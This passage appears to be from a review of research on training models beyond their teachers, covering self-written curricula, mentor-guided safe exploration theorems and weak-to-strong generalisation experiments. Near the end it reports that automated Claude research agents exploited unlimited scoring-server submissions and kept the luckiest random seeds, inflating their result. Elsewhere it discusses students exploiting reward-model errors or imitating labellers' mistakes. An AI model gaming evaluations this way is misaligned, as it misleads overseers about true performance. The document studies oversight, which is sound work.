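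4. The student returns to its earlier state and the cycle starts again. When the average reward over recent rounds passes a small threshold, the best-trained student becomes the new starting point, and the teacher has to help that one improve.

At the end, Sundaram and colleagues collected the practice sets that had led to these promotions, between 128 and 256 problems in all, and trained a fresh student on them together with the hard problems. For MATH, one of the collections, the table shows the share of reserved problems that the student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

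| Training | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6% |
| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts per problem | about 12% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's practice problems | about 19% |

The student's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt rose roughly fourfold, but only from 0.5% to about 2%. On another collection, HARP, the gain over 32 attempts was 4.2 percentage points. The practice problems also helped on a third collection that had played no part in training the teacher, by 6 points for those written with MATH as the goal and 3 for those written with HARP. (The "unsolvable" problems were not strictly impossible, since a fresh round of attempts by the untrained model solved a few of them.)

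Surprisingly, only 32.8% of the promoted problems had a fully correct answer, while 63% were well-posed, meaning that they made mathematical sense, according to another language model that Sundaram and colleagues used as a judge. They conclude that the structure of a question matters more than the correctness of its answer for a stuck student. For comparison, they trained another teacher to write problems of medium difficulty for the student, without measuring progress on the hard ones. Its answers were correct more often (55%), but its students did worse.

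That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, because the other teacher's questions were also much less varied, and nobody trained students on the same questions with corrected answers. The students also went on to practise on real problems with correct answers, which could undo some of the damage from wrong ones. Still, the results show that a teacher can be useful without being able to do the task, since the trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems.

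Practising on SOAR's MATH problems gave students about 75% of the gain they got from MATH's 6,750 official training problems. Having a model write its own practice problems is therefore mainly of interest where no textbook exists. It also takes a lot of compute, since every reward requires training several students, and Sundaram and colleagues tried it on only one small model.

### What happens without an outside test

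A system that writes its own curriculum and also decides what counts as good practice can fail to help its students. Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers that aimed for medium difficulty. Some wrote effective problems, but the students of one made little or no progress on any of the three collections.

The three also tended to write the same few kinds of question. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with a score that estimates how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains. The untrained model scored about 35, and teachers rewarded for real progress scored between 32 and 35. Those that aimed for medium difficulty scored about 11. A teacher can keep producing questions of medium difficulty indefinitely from a narrow range, but a student that practises only one kind of question soon stops improving on a varied set of hard problems. Sundaram and colleagues also cite earlier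 studies in which long training on rewards that a model generated for itself ended in sudden collapse.

Measuring progress on real problems prevented this loss of variety, but the teacher's rewards still levelled off within about 200 rounds, and no run reached more than four promotions. A larger model might have gone further, and Sundaram and colleagues stopped at 200 rounds partly because of the cost.

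When a system is called autonomous, it also matters which model marks the answers. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) describe their system, *Socratic-Zero*, as fully autonomous and start it with just 100 questions. Its student, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 56.1% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for training on a fixed set of machine-written problems. But a separate model with 235 billion parameters rewrote the problems that the student had failed, supplied the solutions and judged the answers. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how a student would do without a stronger model to learn from.

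### Hints that disappear

A stronger teacher can help more directly by showing part of a solution. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave 2,000 competition problems to a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The student failed 147 of them in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of ordinary training on the whole collection, it still failed more than three quarters of those 147 in all eight attempts.

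Zhu and Han then had a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write step-by-step solutions, and gave the student the opening steps as a hint. Before any training, these hints greatly affected how many of the 147 problems the student solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Share of the solution revealed | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
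| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

A hint thus turns a hopeless problem into one the student sometimes solves. To keep the student from depending on hints, Zhu and Han limit how many steps of each problem's solution the program can reveal. At first, the limit allows the whole solution. Each time the problem comes up, the program reveals a random number of steps up to the limit. If at least half of the student's attempts succeed, that number becomes the new limit. Otherwise the limit stays the same, because a student that is improving quickly may well succeed next time. The limit therefore never rises, and once it reaches zero the student always works without hints.

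Training on 128 of these problems raised the student's average score on nine tests from 36.8% to 47.3%. Ordinary training on all 2,000 problems, without hints, reached 44.3%. A smaller student, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 34.0% with the method and 31.3% with ordinary training. The method used far fewer problems but as many training steps, and it relied on written solutions that the ordinary run did not have. On two of the nine tests, the larger student did slightly better with ordinary training.

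SOAR and the disappearing hints solve the same problem with different resources. A SOAR teacher needs only hard problems with known answers, not a stronger model, but it has to discover useful practice by trial and error. Zhu and Han's student gets precise help with each problem, as long as somebody else can solve it. They had to leave out 11 of the 147 problems because DeepSeek-V3.2 could not solve them. The problems this method has to leave out would be the interesting ones for the most capable model in the world.

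### What the autocurriculum theorems prove

An autocurriculum is a curriculum that a model derives from its own results. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* that it can greatly reduce the resources that training requires. They assume that a verifier can tell whether a final answer is right, that some model of the same kind as the student would get every answer right, and that the student can ask an expert for flawless worked solutions.

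In their method, the verifier marks the student's answers, and the expert then solves only problems that the student got wrong. A new model learns from those solutions and joins the earlier models in a vote. Each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining errors. If ε is the error rate that the developer will accept and d measures how complicated the possible models are, the usual method needs roughly d/ε expert solutions, while this one needs roughly d·log(1/ε). Reducing the error rate from 10% to 0.1% would then take about three times as many solutions, instead of a hundred times as many. The number of problems that the verifier must mark still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

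A similar result holds without an expert, provided that the untrained model occasionally produces correct reasoning. If it does so about once in C attempts, ordinary training needs roughly C·d/ε attempts, and the autocurriculum needs about C·d + d/ε. With C at 1,000 and an acceptable error rate of 1%, that is 100,000d attempts for ordinary training and 1,100d for the autocurriculum. The autocurriculum needs fewer because the C·d attempts that make up for the model's weak start don't increase as the acceptable error rate falls.

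If correct reasoning never appears, C is infinite and the result doesn't help. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem for long calculations, such as keeping a running total. A student that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps correctly about 35% of the time, but a hundred steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that such a student can start with short stretches that it sometimes gets right, learn those reliably, and join them into longer ones, without ever having to find a complete long solution by chance. The proof covers deterministic calculations in which each step depends only on the current state and the next input, and much real reasoning doesn't divide cleanly into such steps.

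These theorems concern the cost of learning when somebody can already recognise success. They offer no way to obtain a verifier where none exists.

### Where checking is no easier than doing

Checking is often easier than doing because the solver has to search through many possibilities and the checker looks at only one. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but one multiplication confirms the answer, 83 × 97. A timetable in which no two classes may clash is also easier to check than to create. Software can check a mathematical proof in a formal language line by line, however long the proof took to find. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Proofs in ordinary prose need expert readers, who can easily fall behind a machine that writes quickly.

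How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the question. Anyone can add up the length of a delivery route, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the shortest one. A security tester can prove that a program has a hole by breaking in, but no number of failed attempts proves that it has none. A reader has to read the original to know whether a summary has left out anything important.

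Even in Go, the rules only determine who won a finished game. Deciding whether a move in the middle of the game is good takes about as much skill as playing well. AlphaGo Zero got round this by playing a huge number of games, 29 million in the 40-day run. A government can't try out an economic policy millions of times, and a doctor can't give the same patient every drug in turn from the same starting condition. The results arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other causes. A legal argument, an essay or advice on a moral dilemma may have no result to measure, so checking the work means asking someone to judge it.

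A verifier may also check less than its users would like. In Rajaraman and colleagues' theorems, the verifier checks only the final answer, so a student that reaches the right number through a faulty argument gets full marks. That may be acceptable for a puzzle, but an engineer who plans to reuse the argument when designing another bridge needs to know whether it is sound.

A student can become far more capable than its teachers if a good verifier exists. The teachers don't need to know how to do the task, but they still have to define what counts as doing it well. If no program can apply that standard, people have to, and a model can produce work much faster than an expert can read it, so the process is limited more by the teachers' judgement than by their skill.

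## Learners that ask a mentor for help: what has been proved

AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without lasting harm because each new game started from an empty board. But a surgical robot or a self-driving car can make a mistake that later successes can't undo. Such a learner needs advice before it acts, because feedback afterwards may come too late. Several theorems establish how well a learner can do with a mentor's help and how often it has to ask for it.

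### Learning without second chances

In the usual model, the learner, or agent, chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The outcome can depend on everything that has happened so far, and nobody resets the environment. A common measure of the agent's prospects is the expected value of

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, the next hundred steps carry about 63% of the weight. At any step the agent may hand control to a mentor or ask what the mentor would do.

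*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent choosing between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. A mentor who knows can tell it with one answer. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, or that somebody periodically returns it to the start.

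### Why trying everything ends in disaster

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, they eventually do about as well as is still possible from their current position. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows, but an agent still has to be reckless to meet it.

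Suppose an agent has tried some course of action a thousand times without benefit and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that has matched the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt 1,001. The agent would miss that reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to any number of attempts and any plan that a computer could carry out. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every such plan in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

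If one of those plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the real environment offers no way to earn near-maximum reward forever, the agent will almost surely either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the loss of that ability incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the world normally has the means to destroy itself.

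An agent can also explore less. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, may stop exploring once the expected benefit no longer justifies the risk, and may then never discover a good strategy that somebody else already knows.

### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and possible mentor strategies, and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control falls towards zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

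The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, and over 20 simulations it earned more on average than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

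Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. When it pursues reward by itself, it may still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and cause a disaster.

### Pessimism and precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the protection to the agent's own choices. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a set level β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst case across these models is best. It tends to hand control to the mentor when the mentor might do much better than this worst case, and always does so when this worst case has zero value.

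"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it handing control to the mentor falls to zero. It also proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. Nobody has to define the event in advance or tell the agent that it is bad.

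To see why, take some event, such as a release of toxic gas, and imagine a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can refute this doomsday model before the event. If β is high enough to keep the model under consideration, every plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or hands over control. The probability that this protection fails is at most

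(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave the doomsday model. If w is one in a million, keeping this limit below 1% requires β to be above 99.999999%.

The theorem requires the agent to start by assigning some probability, however small, to the true environment and to the mentor's actual strategy. Real rewards must stay above some positive minimum, and a computer must be able to recognise the event within set limits on time and memory. The agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the reward is 1 for choosing heads and ½ for choosing tails, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

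Cohen and Hutter could not say how quickly the agent catches up with its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give a rate for a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a large loss, −L, so after a long run of good rewards the agent has much more to lose than to gain from a novel plan. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also lets one of several mentors act for a while at random moments, which become rarer over time.

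Over T steps, the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor on at most roughly T^(2/3) steps, or 10,000 in a million if constants are ignored. This comparison excludes mentors that the agent almost never selects. The safety result covers events that a short computer program could recognise. It guarantees that if such an event happens, a mentor triggers it before the agent's own optimising does.

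### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

These agents have to weigh a vast range of possible worlds, which is rarely practical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this calculation with an assumption about similarity. It multiplies the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps safely. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's therefore has to approach zero, because a low average risk is not enough.

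Their main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor gave advice in situation x′ and the agent follows it in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what fresh advice would give by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some fixed number L. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, for instance, probably carry similar risks if they are otherwise alike. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the distance measure has to treat the two spots as dissimilar.

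This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections, where the safe action in one section is independent of the safe actions in the others. An agent that asks only rarely has to guess in most sections, because it never asks about them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps the wrong guesses make catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

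The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's strategy to belong to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. The agent takes a weighted vote among candidate strategies and adjusts the weights by asking the mentor at random steps. It also compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action it now proposes, and asks if none is close enough. This comparison uses only situations in which the agent asked for this second reason. The vote limits how often the agent errs, and the distance rule limits how much risk each error adds. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the total extra risk over T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps with a question approaches zero as T increases.

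The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments where their actions have permanent effects. The number of questions the agent asks and the total reward it loses relative to the mentor both grow no faster than roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many possible situations.

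### How quickly the questions become rarer

When one number describes the situation, the number of questions in the 2025 result grows as the number of steps to the power ¾. If the unknown constants are set to one, a run of 10,000 steps takes 1,000 questions and a run of a million steps takes about 31,600. The total rises, but the share of steps with a question falls from 10% to about 3%. The table shows how this share changes when the situation takes more numbers to describe.

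| Numbers needed to describe a situation | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 43% |

With ten numbers, the share reaches 10% only after 10²² steps, and a camera image contains far more than ten. These are worst-case upper limits, so a real agent might ask much less often. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that starting with a collection of examples could greatly reduce how often the agent needs to ask.

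The limits for Golden Handcuffs don't depend on the number of dimensions, but the agent also relies heavily on its mentors for a long time. At step t, an agent acting on its own starts a random mentor session with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. At γ = 0.99, however, a session lasts about 115 steps at step 1,000 and 230 at step one million. Mentors are therefore in control about 93% of the time around step 1,000, 70% around step one million and 26% around step one billion, not counting the times when a low predicted value triggers mentor control.

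### When the learner outgrows its mentor

All these results guarantee roughly the mentor's level of performance, and some leave room to exceed it. Plaut and colleagues' agents have little basis for improving on the mentor, because they learn only from the mentor's answers and never observe a reward. The 2025 paper cites an analysis by Kosoy in which an agent eventually earns the best possible reward if the mentor is always safe and sometimes takes the best action. The second condition may not hold for a superhuman learner, because its mentor might never take the best action.

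The immediate obstacle is computation. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only with very simple models of the world. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for use, partly because it must perfectly measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody can yet do.

Approximation may help if the errors stay small. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates how much error is tolerable when the agent decides whether to call the mentor, in a simplified version of Golden Handcuffs with a finite horizon. If L is 99 and the agent's predictions about whole courses of events are off by at most one percentage point for every plan it considers, its estimate of value can be off by a full point, even with perfect planning. A value near 1 is two points above the threshold of −1, so an error of two percentage points could use up the margin. A larger L makes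 the agent more cautious but also requires more accurate predictions.

As the learner improves, the assumption that the mentor is safe is likely to fail first. The learner asks for help when a situation is new to it. While it is a beginner, many of these situations are routine for the mentor. Once it has more experience than the mentor, they will often be new to the mentor too, so it will be asking for help where the mentor is least prepared to give it.

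Cohen and Hutter argue that a mentor can avoid a danger without recognising it, because some disasters require a long, complicated sequence of actions that a person would never take by accident. Similarly, Ebtekar and Cohen require the mentor to know only one safe action, whereas a supervisor who vetoes bad actions has to recognise every catastrophic one. This reasoning is good when stopping is safe, as when a chemist declines to start an experiment they don't understand. But a pilot who takes over halfway through an unfamiliar manoeuvre may not know any safe action, and the theorems then offer no protection because they don't rule out disasters that the mentor causes.

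Pessimism makes such situations less likely by keeping the agent away from unprecedented events, but these include good ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first cure for a disease to the mentor, for example. It could still become superhuman at familiar work, such as doing a known operation more reliably than any surgeon. The protection against an event also ends once the event has happened, so a single mistake by the mentor can remove that protection.

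Plaut and colleagues argue that dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". This would rule out many of the uses people want a superhuman learner for, unless better tools can improve the mentor's judgement. *Learning When Not to Learn*, a 2025 paper on risk-sensitive abstention, considers learners that can decline a risky choice, but declining helps only when it is safe to do so.

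Cohen, Catt and Hutter end with the example of parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that a child who explores might break an arm but not their neck. Developers can similarly train a model in a setting where every mistake is reversible. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations after deployment.

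## Weak-to-strong generalisation: the experiments

A teacher who labels answers has to know the right answer, whereas a mentor can protect a learner by knowing one safe action. When the student is more capable than the teacher, many of the labels will be wrong. Researchers can't easily test how far such labels would hold back a superhuman model taught by people, because nobody would have the correct answers to check its work against. So they used a small language model in place of the people and a much larger one in place of the superhuman student.

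### Three training runs

A team at OpenAI introduced this set-up in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had in mind tasks such as judging a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably check for safety. For each task they trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers. This model is the teacher.
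2. The teacher labelled a fresh set of examples, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. This model is the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have achieved with a perfect teacher.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

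PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduced all the teacher's mistakes would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR. Because the measure is relative, a student at 61% also scores 0.5 if its teacher is at 60% and the ceiling is 62%, although it has gained only one point.

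Burns and colleagues had reason to expect a PGR above zero. A model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether code does what the user asked for. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for, which is elicitation rather than instruction. If the student lacks the ability, this argument doesn't apply.

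### Language, chess and human preferences

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining text, but pretraining the smallest took roughly a ten-millionth of the computing power used for the largest. Burns and colleagues gave them three kinds of task. The first used 22 datasets of language questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the tone of a text, which they converted into yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the best move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, using OpenAI's data on which answers people preferred during the development of ChatGPT.

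Students beat their teachers in almost every combination of task and model size, but by very different margins. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and larger students recovered a larger share. In chess, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker than the student. With the same teacher, larger chess students recovered a smaller share, though a chain of intermediate models helped. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when teacher and student were fairly close.

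The result on language questions disproves the simplest version of the ceiling on imitation, since a student can learn from faulty labels and make fewer errors than the labels contain. But reward modelling matters most for teaching a superhuman assistant, because an assistant trained with a reward model that has its teacher's blind spots will acquire them too. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback, without improvements, would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They could not explain why results were so much worse on reward modelling than on the language questions.

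These results date from 2023 and come from models that are now old. They also cover only the reward model's accuracy. Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant with it, so they could not see whether a student optimising hard against the reward model would find and exploit its remaining errors.

### When more training makes the student worse

The students' success depends on learning their teachers' labels incompletely. Training pushes a student to match those labels, and with unlimited data it would eventually match all of them and lose its advantage. Burns and colleagues saw the beginnings of this in reward modelling. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. It had not seen any example twice, so it was learning the kinds of mistake the teacher makes rather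 than memorising particular examples.

Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language questions. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because finding that moment requires the correct answers.

Larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn the teacher's habits. Large pretrained models seem to have difficulty fitting the errors of small ones, at least with limited training data.

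In reward modelling, before training the student on the teacher's labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and the assistant's answers, without any information about which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, and combining it with ideal stopping brought the PGR to 30% to 40%. They think this extra training makes the relevant distinctions more prominent in the student, so a poor teacher can point to them more easily. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have picked up information it should not have had.

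### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement on language questions came from encouraging the student to trust itself. Normally, training pulls the student's prediction towards the teacher's label. Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which in effect replaces that label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is usually one half. Suppose the teacher assigns a 30% probability to an answer being correct, and the student assigns 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student's prediction towards 30%, so its verdict eventually changes to 0. With the confidence loss, the student's 80% rounds to 1, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, and the student's verdict can stay at 1. If the teacher had assigned 70%, the target would have been 0.85, and training would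 have made the student more confident in a verdict that the teacher shared.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some datasets, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on. The confidence loss made results slightly worse for smaller students and on some datasets.

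EleutherAI repeated the experiment with publicly available models, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. They tried 25 collections of questions, four of which were so easy that every model was nearly perfect. The student beat its teacher on all the other 21. The confidence loss improved the result on 16 of those 21, but the average improvement was small enough to arise by chance about one time in seven. This is consistent with the original finding, where the loss also made little difference to OpenAI's models of about this size. Several other ideas also failed. Discarding the labels that looked most suspicious usually gave poor results, and having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels brought no consistent gain.

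EleutherAI's attempts may have failed because the student was already using nearly everything it knew about these tasks, as the group suggests, or because the methods could not elicit the knowledge it wasn't using.

### How people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and the situation it represents, and both probably make their results look too good.

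One difference between these experiments and the future case is how easily the student can imitate its teacher. A future model that has read a large part of what people have written will be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. When it trains on human labels, it may learn to predict what a human labeller would say, because that fits the labels better than the truth does. It would then give human-level answers even when it could give better ones. GPT-4 had no comparable practice in predicting the errors of small language models, so it had less opportunity to learn to imitate its teacher.

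The other concerns what the student already knows. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contained simple science questions like the ones in the test, along with people's answers, so a weak teacher only had to bring out knowledge that competent people had written down. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a model would have to acquire such knowledge in some other way, as AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions by playing. A teacher may find that kind of knowledge harder to bring out.

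Burns and colleagues tried once to remove this second difference, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a model that had learned from photographs without labels. The student still did much better than its teacher. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. AlexNet classified 54.9% of the photographs correctly, the student 66.8% and the ceiling model 74.5%, so the student recovered about 61% of the gap. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without labels in its pretraining data. But most people can tell what a photograph shows, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge that people lack.

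### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

In all these experiments the teacher labelled examples much like those it had trained on. People who teach a superhuman system would often have to label things unlike anything they have seen. Jeon and colleagues compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine.

To imitate this situation, Jeon and colleagues trained the teacher on ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs damaged in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the student was less accurate than its teacher. They then used three collections of images in which the setting changes naturally. The table gives accuracy, and its fourth column shows the results of RAVEN, a method they propose as a remedy.

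| Images | Teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, RAVEN with three teachers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

With a single teacher, the students recovered less than 2% of the gap on average, although they were capable of far more.

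RAVEN trains a student on labels from several teachers and learns how much weight to give each teacher. In the first stage, the student trains only on examples that all the teachers label the same way, since those labels are more likely to be right. After that, training alternates between moving the student towards a weighted average of the teachers' labels and shifting the weights towards the teachers whose labels best fit the student's predictions. Without the first stage, the weights would shift towards whichever teacher happened to match the untrained student's early guesses.

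By the end, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without having seen a correct answer. On average, RAVEN recovered 16% of the gap with three teachers, compared with 10% when all three counted equally. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement, which is correct as a ratio, but about five sixths of the gap remained.

The method did better in a test on human preferences, where teachers trained to judge which answers are helpful had to judge which are harmless. A student trained by one such teacher recovered 22% of the gap, and RAVEN raised this to 59%. Some of the figures for text need to be read with care. In one medical test, the teacher scored 25.7% and the ceiling model 27.6%, so RAVEN's PGR of 43% is a gain of less than one percentage point over the teacher.

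The teachers in the main experiments had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting points. RAVEN also helped when the teachers differed in design or training data, though it recovered only about 10% of the gap in each case. Human experts differ in more ways, but they also share textbooks and assumptions. If all the teachers make the same mistake, no set of weights can correct it, and the same limit applied to imitating many chess players.

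### Declining a label

A student could also ignore the teacher on questions where it doesn't need help. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. For example, one model estimated a 99.6% chance that it knew whether uncontrolled cell division leads to cancer, but only a 13.4% chance that it knew whether "acid snow" is what forms when certain oxides dissolve in rain.

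The table shows the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter student taught by GPT-2 on three of the sets of language questions that OpenAI had used.

| Questions | Teacher | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
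| Common sense about a story (CosmosQA) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student less accurate than its teacher. This is a risk of training a student on its own predictions, because the loss reinforces wrong predictions as readily as right ones. The same loss helped when the student had a better teacher, which scored 78.9% on BoolQ. The selective method did better in all six comparisons, but it still recovered only 15% of the gap on BoolQ with the weak teacher.

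The selective method has an advantage over the others in the table because it uses some correct answers. Training the student to recognise when it can answer correctly requires questions with known answers, which Lang and colleagues took from another collection of science questions. They report that the skill carries over to other subjects and to harder questions. In practice, people would have to train the student on questions they can answer and rely on it for questions they can't. If it is overconfident on the harder questions, it will discard labels that could have corrected it.

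### Automated researchers take up the problem

By 2026, AI agents were researching weak-to-strong generalisation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. The student model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 0.5 billion. The main task was reward modelling on chat answers, where the 2023 experiments had their weakest results.

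For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each had a place to run experiments and a vague suggestion about where to start, and they shared findings and code through a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, so the student was almost as good as if it had trained on correct answers.

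Most of the successful methods use the student's own knowledge to decide how much to trust each label. One of the simplest is a curriculum in which the student trains for two rounds on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then for three rounds on all of them, with smaller adjustments so that it keeps what it learned first. This reached 0.68. Another method, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example from the teacher's confidence and the student's answers to several phrasings of the question. It then combines the teacher's and student's answers into a corrected label.

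A method that reached 0.93 looks for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better answers from worse ones, and gives more weight to examples where this pattern matches the teacher's judgement. It then trains the student to be consistent. For example, a student that gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B should give A the same chance when B comes first. This training doesn't require anyone to know which answer is better.

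The agents did worse without the starting suggestions. They soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best result was a little under three times the human one. A fixed sequence of research steps also held them back, because it kept them from trying an idea in a small test before running a full experiment.

The comparison with the human researchers is uneven, because the agents had more working hours than two people can fit into a week and could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions in effect turned their test questions into material for choosing between methods. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The figure of 0.97 therefore probably overestimates how well the method would do on new questions of the same kind.

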